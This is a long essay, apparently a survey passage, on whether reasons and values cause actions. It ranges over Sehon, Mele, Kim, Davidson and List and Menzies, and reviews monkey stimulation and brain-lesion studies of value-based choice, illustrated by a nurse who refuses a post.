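The American philosopher Scott Sehon thinks that we explain an action by the goal for which the agent did it, and that such teleological explanations do not reduce to causal ones. According to a review of his 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he looks for three things in a good explanation of this kind. The behaviour should be a suitable way of reaching the goal, given the agent's beliefs and circumstances. The goal should be of value to her. It should also be true that she would have acted differently if the goal had required it.

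The last of these is his answer to Davidson. *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* (Baril, 2020) describes Sehon's example of Sally, who withdraws life support from her comatose and dying father. She wants him to die with dignity, but she would also like to be free of the hospital bills. Suppose the hospital had charged more to withdraw life support than to continue it. If she would still have withdrawn it, she was acting for his dignity; otherwise, she was acting to save money. Similarly, the nurse's friends could ask whether she would have refused a post that did not require a move.

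But as the earlier discussion of her dread showed, she might have refused such a post out of concern for her patients and still have refused this one only out of dread. The review gives a similar case, in which Joe turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. He might have turned it up even if his wife had been out, and still have been trying to annoy her today. So what people would have done is good evidence of their goals, but it doesn't make something their goal. Sehon can accept this, because he thinks facts about goals are basic and explain what people would have done. But that brings his answer to Davidson closer to Dancy's than it first appeared.

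Sehon also accepts that behaviour can be more or less of an action. The less sense it makes given the agent's goals, the less it counts as something she does. This is an odd description of a man who takes a third slice of cake against his better judgement, since he may feel that he took it fully deliberately.

On this theory, how behaviour came about does not matter, so neither does the origin of a person's values. The philosopher Alfred Mele, a leading defender of the causal theory, imagined a lazy philosopher, Beth, whose dean secretly has neurologists implant in her the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth can't get rid of them. She works for fourteen hours the next day, thinks about her new life, and embraces it. Her behaviour makes excellent sense given her new values, so it is free on Sehon's theory. Mele thinks Beth is not responsible for it. The reviewer agrees, and points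 out that Sehon himself admits that free action requires reasons that are really one's own.

### Norm and the Martians

Mele's main objection is about control. In his example, a man called Norm starts up a ladder to fetch his hat. When he is halfway up, Martians shut down parts of his brain so that he cannot even try to climb. They move his limbs with rays instead and make it seem to him that he is climbing as usual. They can read his mind, and they would give him back control as soon as he changed his plan.

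Norm wants his hat, and his movements are a good way of getting it. If he had thought the hat was in the garden, his body would have walked there. He therefore passes Sehon's test, but Mele says that Norm is not climbing the ladder, because the Martians are moving him.

Sehon replied that Norm really is acting if the Martians are completely reliable. If they took over while Norm was picking up a gun to shoot his philosophy professor, we would hold him responsible for shooting the professor, which suggests that he did shoot him. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting if the Martians are unreliable, but he says that his theory gives the same result, because in many slightly different circumstances the Martians would have ignored Norm's plans and his body would have done something useless for his goals.

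Mele answered that a man who hires a killer is responsible for the shooting of his victim, though he did not shoot anybody. Sehon objected that this man at least hired someone, whereas Norm, on Mele's account, did nothing. But Norm had started to pick up a gun to commit murder, and he deserves considerable blame for that. As the reviewer points out, people who doubt that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for squeezing it. In another version, an equally reliable, invisible Martian uses a tentacle to pull Norm's paralysed finger against the trigger. It would be very strange to say that Norm pulled the trigger in this case.

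Sehon's reply about the unreliable Martians is even weaker. Mele imagined that the Martians consider interfering with Norm but decide not to, and Norm walks to the kitchen for a beer. Norm is obviously acting. But the Martians would have interfered in many slightly different circumstances, so by Sehon's reasoning he isn't acting. Baril knows of no reply from Sehon to this case.

Sehon's best example is Jane, a woman with a paralysed finger. Doctors put a tiny device in the finger and another in her skull. When the skull device detects that she is about to move the finger, a computer signals to the finger device, which moves the finger as she intended. Most people would probably say that Jane moves her finger, although the reviewer doubts it. But they would say so because the equipment does the job of a nerve and makes no decisions of its own. This suggests that it matters how Jane's intention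 leads to the movement, and Sehon's theory has no place for that.

Mele therefore has the stronger argument. He shows that behaviour can fit an agent's goal, in actual and possible circumstances, without being something the agent does. However, he does not show that the causal theory is true. Norm's plan does cause his body to climb, through the Martians who read it, so a causal theorist also has to explain why this is the wrong way for a plan to cause a movement.

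### Control without causes

Baril tries to give non-causal theorists the account of control they lack. He starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver may do nothing for a mile, but he is satisfied with its speed and direction, and ready and able to step in if they change. Baril calls this standby control. He argues that a person acts when she has this control over a movement and is disposed to endorse it, whatever caused it. She need not endorse it, because endorsing might itself be an action that needs endorsing.

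Norm also seems to have standby control, since the Martians would stop if he changed his mind. Baril answers that Norm's control is only indirect. People can control their heartbeat indirectly, by running, but they can raise an arm without first doing something else. Norm can control his legs only if the Martians act, by giving them back to him. Jane's devices do not perform actions, so she controls her finger directly. This improves on Sehon's answer. If Jane's devices worked only a quarter of the time, Sehon would have to say that she doesn't move her finger even when they work, whereas Baril can say that she does.

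Mele had already objected to Frankfurt that the driver coasts because he wants to, and that this "because" is causal. If the driver had wanted to stop, he would have used the brake. Baril thinks the objection fails, and the driver's wish does not push the car. But being ready to brake seems to mean that wanting to slow down would cause him to move his foot. If so, standby control is a causal power that he happens not to be using.

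The account also works better for letting something continue than for starting it. Unlike something already rolling downhill, the nurse's lips need something to make them say "no". Baril can say that it does not matter what makes them move, provided that she could have stopped them and was disposed to endorse what they did. But a man may be able to hold back a sneeze and be happy to let it come, and his sneezing is still not an action like the nurse's refusal.

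### Why actions fit reasons

Carl Ginet, another non-causal theorist, answers Davidson by saying that an intention accompanying an agent's action determines her reason for acting and need not cause the action. If Amelie goes to Chicago intending to see Carol by going there, then seeing Carol is her reason, even if she would also like to see Steve.

In *Why are people often rational?*, a defence of the causal theory, Capraru accepts that Ginet and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge, though the case of Joe and his radio gives reason to doubt this. But he raises a new problem, which is that people are much more likely to do something when they have a reason to do it. We would expect this if their reasons tend to cause their actions, but if reasons cause nothing, it looks like an enormous coincidence. George Wilson, who defended a view like Sehon's, replied to a similar question that it is a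 fundamental fact about agents that they would not even try to do something without an objective, but calling the pattern fundamental does not explain it.

Anscombe's followers could reply that a coincidence requires two separate things, and that they see the reason for an action as part of the action. This reply may work for intentions, which can begin when the action does, but it works less well for values. The nurse had valued her patients for years before anyone offered her another post. A colleague who knew this could have predicted her refusal, so whatever made that prediction reliable existed before she picked up the telephone.

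One way to avoid the coincidence is to allow that her valuing is a cause, but not in the way that a nerve impulse is. Stoutland criticises Sehon along these lines in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, holding that many everyday explanations of what people do are causal, but in a different sense from the explanations of physics. This view gives up the claim that reasons are not causes.

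### Two standpoints on one choice

Immanuel Kant thought that people can regard themselves both as part of nature, where every event has a cause, and as rational beings who act on principles. Some of his followers use this to explain how the same choice can have both causes and reasons. The nurse's colleague may predict from her character and habits that she will refuse. But if the nurse studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion, she would still have to decide whether to refuse, and for that she needs reasons. The American Kantian Christine Korsgaard therefore denies that a reason is a mental state that precedes and causes the action. In a phrase that Singh quotes, the reason is "embodied in the action itself".

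Kennelly (2022), in *A Practical Conception of the Kantian Bifurcation*, finds an instability in the view that causes and reasons can never conflict because they answer different questions. He argues that once we place a person's perceptions and desires in the order of causes, there is no room left there for her reason, so we have to keep switching between two pictures of her. He suggests that saying causes determined something most basically means excluding it from what we evaluate, while saying norms constrain it means including it. This fits some cases well. If a drug had confused the nurse when she refused, nobody would ask whether she had refused wisely. But people often give a cause for an action and still evaluate it. A ward sister may explain that a nurse gave the wrong dose because she had slept only three hours, and still think that she should have checked the label.

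Distinguishing the two standpoints doesn't answer Davidson either. While the nurse deliberates, she has both her patients and the dreaded move in mind, and she asks what to do. Davidson's question comes up afterwards, when she wonders which of these reasons she acted on. She can review them to see which was better, but she may have acted on the other. To find out what moved her, she has to look at herself as her colleague does, and the Kantians themselves say she will find causes from that standpoint.

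## Whether physical causes leave values anything to do

When the nurse asks what made her refuse the better-paid post, she is looking for causes, and she hopes her concern for her patients was one of them. An argument from the American philosopher Jaegwon Kim casts doubt on that hope. If a state of her brain was enough to make her refuse, her concern seems to have played no part in causing the refusal.

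### Kim's exclusion argument

A causal theorist may answer that the nurse's valuing was that brain state, which leaves open which of the state's properties made her refuse. One thing has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to what it causes. When someone drops a square paperweight into soft clay, the dent is square because the paperweight is, and the paperweight's colour makes no difference. Robb, Heil and Gibb (2023) use this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* to explain why philosophers now worry about mental properties more than about minds. Suppose that a single event in the nurse's brain was both a pattern of neural firing and an episode of caring about her patients. If it made her refuse only because it was a pattern of firing, her caring made no more difference to her refusal than the paperweight's colour makes to the dent.

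Kim argued that every mental property is in this position unless it is itself a physical property. Let N be the pattern of firing in the nurse's brain when she hears the offer. Applied to her, his argument goes like this:

1. Her valuing is a different property from N, since a colleague could value the same patients with a different pattern in her brain.
2. Her valuing supervenes on N. Philosophers say that the mental supervenes on the physical if people cannot differ mentally without differing physically. So anyone with N, in surroundings like hers, values these patients too.
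3. By causal closure, her refusal had a sufficient physical cause, and N is the obvious candidate.
4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. Kim called this the exclusion principle.
5. So her valuing did not cause her refusal.

Trenton Merricks's *Review of Kim* sums up the choice this leaves: either mental properties reduce to physical ones, or they have no influence on the physical world. Kim thought the same holds for effects within the mind, so unless the nurse's valuing is a physical property, it could not even cause her to worry about a patient at night.

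Kim favoured reduction, which gives up the first premise. On one version, valuing is a different property in brains like the nurse's than in brains like her colleague's. Each of these properties is identical with a physical property, so there is no separate mental property for the physical one to exclude. But then a ward sister who says that both nurses stayed because of the same attitude is, strictly speaking, wrong.

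Hartmann would have rejected the third premise, since he thought that purposes add to the causes already at work. Most philosophers who want to keep the nurse's valuing as a cause reject the fourth. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, point out that this doesn't make every action like the death of a prisoner whom two soldiers shoot at once, which would be an incredible coincidence. We can ask whether the prisoner would have died if only one soldier had fired. But N guarantees the valuing, so it is no coincidence that they occur together, and we can't sensibly ask what the nurse would have done if she had had N without the valuing.

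Kim's argument also seems to prove too much. Robb, Heil and Gibb note that it threatens every property that different physical arrangements can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. Many arrangements of atoms could presumably realise N, so if the argument shows that the nurse's valuing has no causal power, it may show the same about her neurons. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Others reply that we still need to know what the mistake is.

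### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson had a theory of mind that seemed to give the nurse's valuing a causal role without reducing it to anything physical. In "Mental Events" (1970), he accepted three principles that look inconsistent:

- Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them.
- Whenever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, which is a law without exceptions.
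- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

He based the third principle on how we find out what people think. If the nurse says that she is devoted to her patients but never goes near them, we look for an interpretation of her words and behaviour that makes her seem reasonable. A physicist measuring the current in a nerve does not use reasonableness to interpret the result. Davidson thought this difference meant that mental and physical descriptions would never correspond closely enough for strict laws to connect them.

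Davidson reconciled the three principles by concluding that mental events are also physical events. The nurse's valuing, or its onset when she heard the offer, falls under a strict law because it also has a physical description. He called the theory anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because no strict laws apply to events under their mental descriptions.

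Critics replied that this leaves mental properties with no causal role. The strict law covering the nurse's refusal is stated only in terms of physical properties, so it is unclear why it should matter that the event was also a case of valuing. In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim concluded that anomalous monism makes the mental irrelevant.

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer defended Davidson by arguing that the nurse would not have refused if the event in her brain had not been a case of valuing her patients. Laws with exceptions are enough to support such a claim, just as we can say that a match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, though struck matches sometimes fail to light. Critics reply, as Robb, Heil and Gibb explain, that the valuing may accompany N without helping to cause the refusal. Perhaps she would not have refused without the valuing only because she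 would then have lacked N too. If we could remove the valuing and keep N, she would still refuse.

LePore and Loewer replied that this test is unfair because N fails it too. If we could remove N and keep the valuing, the nurse would still refuse. Louise Antony objected that Davidson is not entitled to this claim. She argued that if no strict laws govern mental properties, nothing follows about what the nurse would do if she kept her valuing but lost N. This is too pessimistic about how well we can predict people, since a colleague who has never heard of N can predict the refusal. But it is a fair complaint about Davidson's theory, which does not explain why such predictions succeed.

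Davidson's considered reply was that events cause other events, but not in virtue of their properties. On his view, asking whether the nurse's valuing caused her refusal by being mental or by being physical is like asking whether it did so by being described in English or in German. But the dent in the clay is square because of the paperweight's shape, not its colour, regardless of how anyone describes it. We can likewise ask which properties of the event in the nurse's brain mattered to her refusal, and anomalous monism leaves that question open.

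### Finding the cause that fits

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the pecking, so by the exclusion principle its being red did not cause the pigeon to peck. Yet the redness does seem to be the cause, because saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include everything that mattered to the effect and nothing else.

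List and Menzies turned this into a test for whether one property makes a difference to another. Across all relevantly similar situations, the second must be present whenever the first is present and absent whenever the first is absent. For example, suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would not have cured her. Taking exactly 150 mg did not either, because 200 mg would also have cured her.

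Suppose the nurse's brain could have been in any of four states when the offer came, with everything else about the phone call unchanged. Its actual state was A.

| Brain state | Values looking after her patients? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Refuses |
| B | Yes | Refuses |
| C | No | Accepts |
| D | No | Accepts |

Switching her from A to B changes which neurons fire but not what she does. Switching her from A or B to C or D changes her answer. Her valuing therefore passes both parts of the test, since she refuses whenever she has it and accepts whenever she lacks it. State A passes only the first part, because it is enough to make her refuse, but she would also have refused in B. So her valuing is the better-matched cause, as redness was for the pigeon.

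This result depends on B being a real possibility. If she would have been in C had she not been in A, then A would have made a difference too. List and Menzies assume that a small change in the brain would leave a person's attitude intact. This assumption is reasonable for the nurse, who has valued her patients for years while her brain has hardly ever been in exactly the same state twice.

Suppose instead that B, which also realises her valuing, makes her accept the post. If B is as close a possibility as A, her valuing no longer makes the difference, because she can have it and still accept. State A does make the difference, since she refuses in A and in no other state. If B is a more remote possibility than A, but closer than C and D, both her valuing and A make the difference. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle, restated in terms of difference-making, is true of some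 systems and false of others. When it is true, the higher-level cause may exclude the lower-level one.

List and Menzies take an example from the philosopher James Woodward about monkeys reaching for things. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. Using the neurons' firing rates, their program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate. Woodward, and List and Menzies after him, therefore say that the monkey reached because of its intention, not because of the particular firing sequence that realised that intention.

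But a firing rate is a physical property too. In the nurse's case, a neuroscientist could point out that being in *either A or B* passes the test exactly when her valuing does. The test shows that the precise state of her brain is too specific to be the best candidate, but not that the best candidate is non-physical. Perhaps her valuing is this broader physical condition, as reductionists would say, in which case it is an earlier physical state. Or perhaps it is a distinct property, because creatures with very different brains could share it, in which case something other than a physical state caused her refusal. In both cases, her valuing made a difference to what she did.

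### Causes that produce and causes that make a difference

Kim would not have accepted this as a refutation. He said his principle concerned causation as production, which he thought was "a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". On this view, the neurons make the nurse's lips move, and what she would have done in state B is irrelevant because she was not in it.

List and Menzies complain that Kim never explained production. Woodward had suggested that one event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of conditions. List and Menzies object that a man's taking a contraceptive pill would then produce his not getting pregnant. That is a good objection to Woodward's suggestion, but Kim could reject the suggestion and say that production requires a physical process leading from cause to effect, and that none leads from the pill to the man's not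 being pregnant.

Muscle contraction is a problem for this stricter idea. A nerve signal makes a muscle contract by releasing calcium, which moves one protein out of the way of others, and the energy for the movement is already stored in the muscle. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer used cases like this to argue that causes often work by removing an obstacle and need not pass anything on to their effects. If Kim required a transfer of energy, the firing in the nurse's brain would not produce the movement of her lips either. If he counted removing an obstacle as producing an effect, he would be relying on what would have happened had the obstacle stayed, the kind of fact he wanted to treat as secondary.

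Kim can still object that values are freeloaders, because what neurons do makes each row of the table true and the valuing adds nothing to any row. He is right about each row, but someone has to compare the rows to learn that A and B belong together and differ from C and D. A hospital manager who wants to keep the nurse needs to know this, because he can act on her attitude to her patients and would learn nothing useful from a list of her neurons.

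Even philosophers who favour the theory of difference-making disagree about it. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to List and Menzies's account, develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether the exclusion principle is false of difference-making. Philosophers also disagree about whether "cause" refers to production, difference-making, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. Difference-making seems more relevant to the puzzle about the nurse, because people who say that her value steered her mean that it helped determine which answer she gave, not that it supplied the energy.

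### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's reply

Whether the good itself could be a cause is a separate question from whether the nurse's valuing could be. Hartmann's timeless values can't pass the test, because they never vary. But the worth of this nurse's staying with these patients could at least be a candidate, since her staying would be worth much less if they were all well, or if someone better at the job were waiting to take over.

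In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that such facts do not explain even our moral beliefs. He compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thinks so, we naturally suppose that there was a proton. Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks they are doing something wrong. To explain this thought, Harman said, we need only suppose that he saw the fire and has a certain moral outlook, not that anything was really wrong. Harman could likewise have said that the nurse's upbringing and what she sees on the ward explain why she thinks her work worthwhile, whether or not it is.

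Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we should ask what would have happened if the children's act had not been wrong. They would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the observer would not have thought that wrong. So the wrongness does seem to affect what he thinks. Harman might ask us to imagine the same cruelty without the wrongness, but Sturgeon answered that this assumes our moral views are badly mistaken. If physicists' theories were badly mistaken, they too might report protons where there were none, but nobody concludes from this that real protons explain nothing.

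Sturgeon's reply also works for the nurse. If staying had not been worthwhile, her patients would not have needed her in the same way, and she would probably have noticed. But their need passes the test too, so the "either A or B" problem returns, and it is worse for worth than it was for valuing. Many people already believe that caring about patients consists in some condition of a person's brain, body and surroundings. The claim that the worth of caring for them consists in facts about pain and relief is much more controversial. If that claim is true, worth can share the effects of those facts, but if worth is something further, it seems to pass the test only because it accompanies the facts that have the effects.

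Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe how such properties could explain an effect without producing it. Suppose that a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting it, but the temperature ensures that some molecules or other will hit it hard enough. In the terms that Robb, Heil and Gibb report, the molecules have causal efficacy, while the temperature has only causal relevance, meaning that it helps explain the crack. Jackson and Pettit apply this distinction to minds, so that the nurse's neurons produce her refusal and her valuing is causally relevant to it. The idea might also extend to worth. Her staying could be worthwhile because she relieves pain, because she calms someone who is frightened, or for many other reasons. If it is worthwhile, there is some such reason for her to notice.

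However, the boiling water is enough to ensure that some molecules break the flask, whereas the worth of staying ensures only that there is something to notice. A nurse who did not care about her patients might notice that worth and still leave. So the worth of staying is relevant to what a nurse does only if she is already sensitive to it in the right way, and her valuing is that sensitivity.

### Oddie on desire as an experience of value

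In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), Graham Oddie argues that facts about value do not depend on anyone's mind, cannot be reduced to other kinds of facts, and cause things. He thinks they affect us through our desires. On his view, wanting something is having it seem good to us, much as a rose seems red to someone looking at it. When the nurse wants to stay and staying is good, that goodness can be affecting her through her desire.

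Chappell (2007), in a review with the same title, explains how Oddie borrows from Yablo to make this possible. Yablo thought that a mental property is related to its physical realisers as red is to crimson and scarlet. Oddie suggests that goodness is related in the same way to the natural features of good things. The target's redness could make the pigeon peck even though the target had to be some particular shade. Likewise, the goodness of staying could move the nurse even though staying had to be good in some particular way, such as by relieving a man's pain.

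Anybody who understands the words knows that crimson is a way of being red. It may be just as obvious to the nurse that relieving pain is a way of being good, but Harman's followers want Oddie to defend that claim. The comparison also requires goodness to be a single property that all good things share. Oddie tests this by asking whether cases that lie between two good cases are also good. Chappell objects that almost any concept would pass, because there are so many ways to arrange cases between two others.

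Oddie's account of desire also has a problem. Iago sees Othello's goodness and hates him for it, so Chappell suggests that Oddie should say only that desiring something is *typically* experiencing it as good. This weaker claim would still suit Oddie's purpose, because a value could act on people through their desires even if envy sometimes interfered.

A nurse who is mistaken about what is good is a harder test. Suppose she was taught to hide from dying patients that they are dying, and she values sparing them this knowledge, but these lies do no good. A dying man asks her whether he will recover, and she says yes. The goodness of the lie can't have moved her, because there was none. Oddie can say that desires are fallible, like perceptions. A white rose looks red in red light, but that doesn't show that red roses never look red because they are red. He is right that mistakes don't show that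 values have no effect when people are not mistaken.

But with the rose, we can say how its colour affects the eye, what the red light changes, and how to find out whether the colour or the light is responsible. The nurse who lies and a nurse who rightly tells the man the truth both respond to his frightened face and to what they have learned. If goodness affected only the truthful nurse, we should be able to find some difference between them that is due to it, beyond differences in their training and in what they notice. Oddie also says that people ought to experience value from their own perspective, which explains how a nurse can rightly care more about her own patients than about those in another hospital. That explains away some apparent mistakes, but not the lie.

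### Myers on reasons that cause beliefs

A more limited claim avoids some of this difficulty. Myers (2025), in *Actions, Normative Reasons, and Causes*, argues that normative reasons play the leading role in causal explanations of *some* normative beliefs and so of some actions. He attributes a similar view to Davidson's late paper "The Objectivity of Value" (1995). Davidson had earlier argued only that people's attitudes cause their actions. Myers thinks that realists who deny that normative properties can be causes face serious challenges as a result. For example, if what counts in favour of an action never affects what people believe about it, it looks like luck when their beliefs are right.

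The lying nurse is no counterexample to Myers, since he can say that her teachers explain her belief. But suppose she later watches a man she lied to discover that he is dying, when it is too late to send for his brother. She comes to believe that she should not have lied to him, and from then on she tells patients the truth. The fact that her lie kept him from sending for his brother in time is a normative reason against lying, and it caused her new belief. Her belief therefore agrees with the reason because of what she saw, not by coincidence.

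Critics will answer that the fact changed her mind because she saw it and cared about the man, and that its being a reason contributed nothing more. This is the objection to anomalous monism, with "normative" in place of "mental". Myers calls Davidson's position "anomalous metanormative naturalism", and it presumably faces the same difficulty. He could reply that she saw many other things that evening, such as the colour of the man's blanket, which did not change her mind because they did not count against lying. But they would also have left her unmoved if they had counted against it in a way she had never learned to care about. The man's loss changed what she did both because it was a reason and because she could take it as one, and a nurse with the same reason but without that ability would have gone on lying.

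## What experiments show about values and human choices

To test for difference-making, we would need to know what the nurse would have done if her brain had been in a different state. Nobody can run that test on her, but neuroscientists have run something like it on monkeys, and studying brain injuries provides a cruder version in people. In this research, "value" means how much an option is worth to the chooser. This is a thin kind of valuing, distinct from what is actually good. A monkey may value grape juice highly even if the juice is damaging its teeth.

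### Changing what a drink is worth to a monkey

A monkey's choices reveal what a drink is worth to it as a rate of exchange. Suppose it prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of peppermint tea, prefers four drops of tea to one of juice, and at three drops to one picks each about half the time. A drop of juice is then worth three drops of tea to this monkey. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, estimated such rates from about 400 choices per session. Leaving aside a term for the order of the offers, they took the probability that a monkey chooses the tea to be

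Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(tea / juice)),

where "tea" and "juice" stand for the amounts on offer, and Φ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at zero. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when the ratio of tea to juice is exp(−a₀/a₁). That ratio is the relative value of the juice. The number a₁ sets how steep the curve is, and when it is small, the monkey often takes the drink that is worth less to it. So interfering with the brain might change what the drinks are worth, or it might leave their worth alone and make the monkey worse at choosing by it.

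In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, encode the value of the goods on offer. But these neurons might have guided learning or attention rather than choice, so Padoa-Schioppa's group at Washington University in St. Louis tested their role by stimulating the region with electrodes in two monkeys. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) describes the two experiments that the group published that year.

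In one experiment, the monkey saw both drinks together while a low current made the neurons for both fire faster. These neurons adjust their firing to the range of offers in the session, so the same increase in firing adds more value to the drink with the wider range. Suppose the tea on offer ranges in worth from 0 to 2 and the juice from 0 to 6, and the neurons for each drink cover its range with the same span of firing rates. Extra firing equal to a tenth of that span then adds 0.2 to the tea's worth to the monkey and 0.6 to the juice's. The current should therefore push the monkey towards the drink with the wider range, and over 96 sessions it tended to do so.

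In the other experiment, the monkey saw one drink and then the other. A higher current during one offer disrupted the neurons' processing of that offer, and the monkey became more likely to choose the other drink.

The 2022 follow-up used currents of 5 to 15 microamps, much weaker than the earlier work's maximum of 125. Ballesta and colleagues stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second offer in 42. The relative value of the drinks hardly changed in either case. But current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two drinks, made the curve shallower. The monkey still completed as many trials and responded as quickly, so it had probably not lost interest. The researchers concluded that this region helps compare values as well as represent them.

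In all these experiments, changing the monkey's brain changed its choices, even though the drinks stayed the same. This is good evidence for the causal theorist's claim that an option's value to an agent affects behaviour through a present state of the agent. It is better evidence than a brain scan, which shows only that some activity accompanies a choice.

Experiments on rodents have given less consistent results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the orbitofrontal region in mice, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part in rats and saw no change in similar choices. They had also seen no change after switching off the outer part. The procedure had clearly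 worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task. The rat results suggest that an animal can sometimes reach the same choice by another route. The monkeys' neurons may still have helped cause their choices, since a state can be a cause of a choice without being necessary for it.

### People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe

In people, much of the causal evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which includes part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describe a patient known as EVR, whose basic intellectual abilities seemed intact after his injury. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still be unable to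 choose.

Earlier studies had found that people with ventromedial frontal damage are unusually prone to choosing in circles, taking A over B, B over C and then C over A. They may have no ranking of the options, or they may have one that fluctuates. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. Each category had ten pairs, and each pair was shown 15 times.

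If a person always chooses by some ranking, even one that changes from one occasion to the next, how often she picks one option over another must stay within certain limits. Suppose she takes A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. Then her ranking puts B above A 20% of the time and C above B 20% of the time. Together these exceptions cover at most 40% of the time, so the ranking is A, B, C at least 60% of the time, and she must take A over C at least that often. None of the 39 tests on patients with ventromedial damage showed a significant breach of such limits, while 5 of the 60 tests on healthy people did.

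The patients with ventromedial damage were less steady, though. Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for each option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. The estimated noise was 0.12 for these patients, compared with 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for people with other frontal damage. The patients also chose in circles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) more often than healthy people, in about 10% of cases against 6%, but so did people with other frontal damage, at 9%. *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* reports that patients with ventromedial damage also rated artworks consistently and chose in line with their ratings, which surprised the researchers. So this region seems to help keep preferences stable, but people can still have preferences and choose by them when it is damaged.

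A different failure is more relevant to acting on a value. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients who had eaten their fill of a food kept selecting the pictures or signs they had learned to associate with it. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses a study of six patients who had specific trouble adjusting their actions when a goal changed. A patient who reaches for more of a food she no longer wants is acting on its past value to her. The nurse would be making the same mistake if she kept visiting a bed out of habit after the patient who needed her had gone home.

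All these groups are small, and most patients have damage on only one side of the region, so the other side may compensate. The region seems to contribute to choosing by value, but it is still unclear how much people depend on it.

### How far the results apply to honesty and care

Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari that the same circuit probably serves choices between candidates in an election, and even the choice of a career or a spouse, which would cover the nurse's refusal. But his monkeys were choosing between amounts of drinks they liked, and honesty is not usually one of the options. A man filling in his tax return can declare his cash earnings or hide them, and his honesty affects which of these looks better to him, or whether he considers hiding them at all. Many people would also refuse to name an amount of money that is worth one lie, though they may have a price without knowing it.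 And a monkey can like grape juice without believing that it is worth liking, a belief that Scheffler includes among the requirements for valuing something.

Some direct evidence about care for others comes from studies of people with ventromedial damage, which Messimeris and colleagues reviewed. In games with money, these people gave less to an anonymous stranger than healthy people did, even when they knew the stranger was suffering. When another player trusted them with money, which the experimenters then tripled, they returned less of it. They were also more willing to approve of killing one person to save several, and when they judged other people's actions, they paid more attention to the harm done and less to intent.

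The findings on fairness are less consistent. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In some studies the patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did. In another they did so only when the money was an abstract sum to be received later, and in a more recent one they were more willing to accept unfair offers. In a game about contributing to a common pot, they cooperated more. Damage to the brain can therefore change how much people do for others, but nobody has shown that it does so by lowering the value they place on fairness, in the way that the current raised the value of a juice.

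Brain scans show activity in this region when people get money or food, and also when they see a fair split or cooperate. Some neuroscientists infer that the brain puts all these things on one scale. Messimeris and colleagues think the evidence on the whole supports this. But they point out that the region may contain different neurons for social and non-social rewards, as some recordings from single neurons suggest.

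### Choices that matter and choices that do not

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge. A brain signal called the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the urge they reported. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate such movements. If his conclusion holds for choices in general, the nurse's conscious concern for her patients might come too late to affect what she does.

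But Libet's subjects had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared such pointless choices with choices that people had reason to care about. Eighteen people saw pairs of charities on a screen. In some blocks of trials, they chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, they pressed the left or right key knowing that each charity would get $500 either way.

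People rated charities and then chose between pairs of them. They took 2.3 seconds on average when their choice affected the charities and 1 second when it did not. Choices that affected the charities agreed with the ratings 91% of the time, with 99% agreement for pairs rated very differently and 83% for pairs rated more alike. Choices that did not affect the charities agreed with the ratings 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

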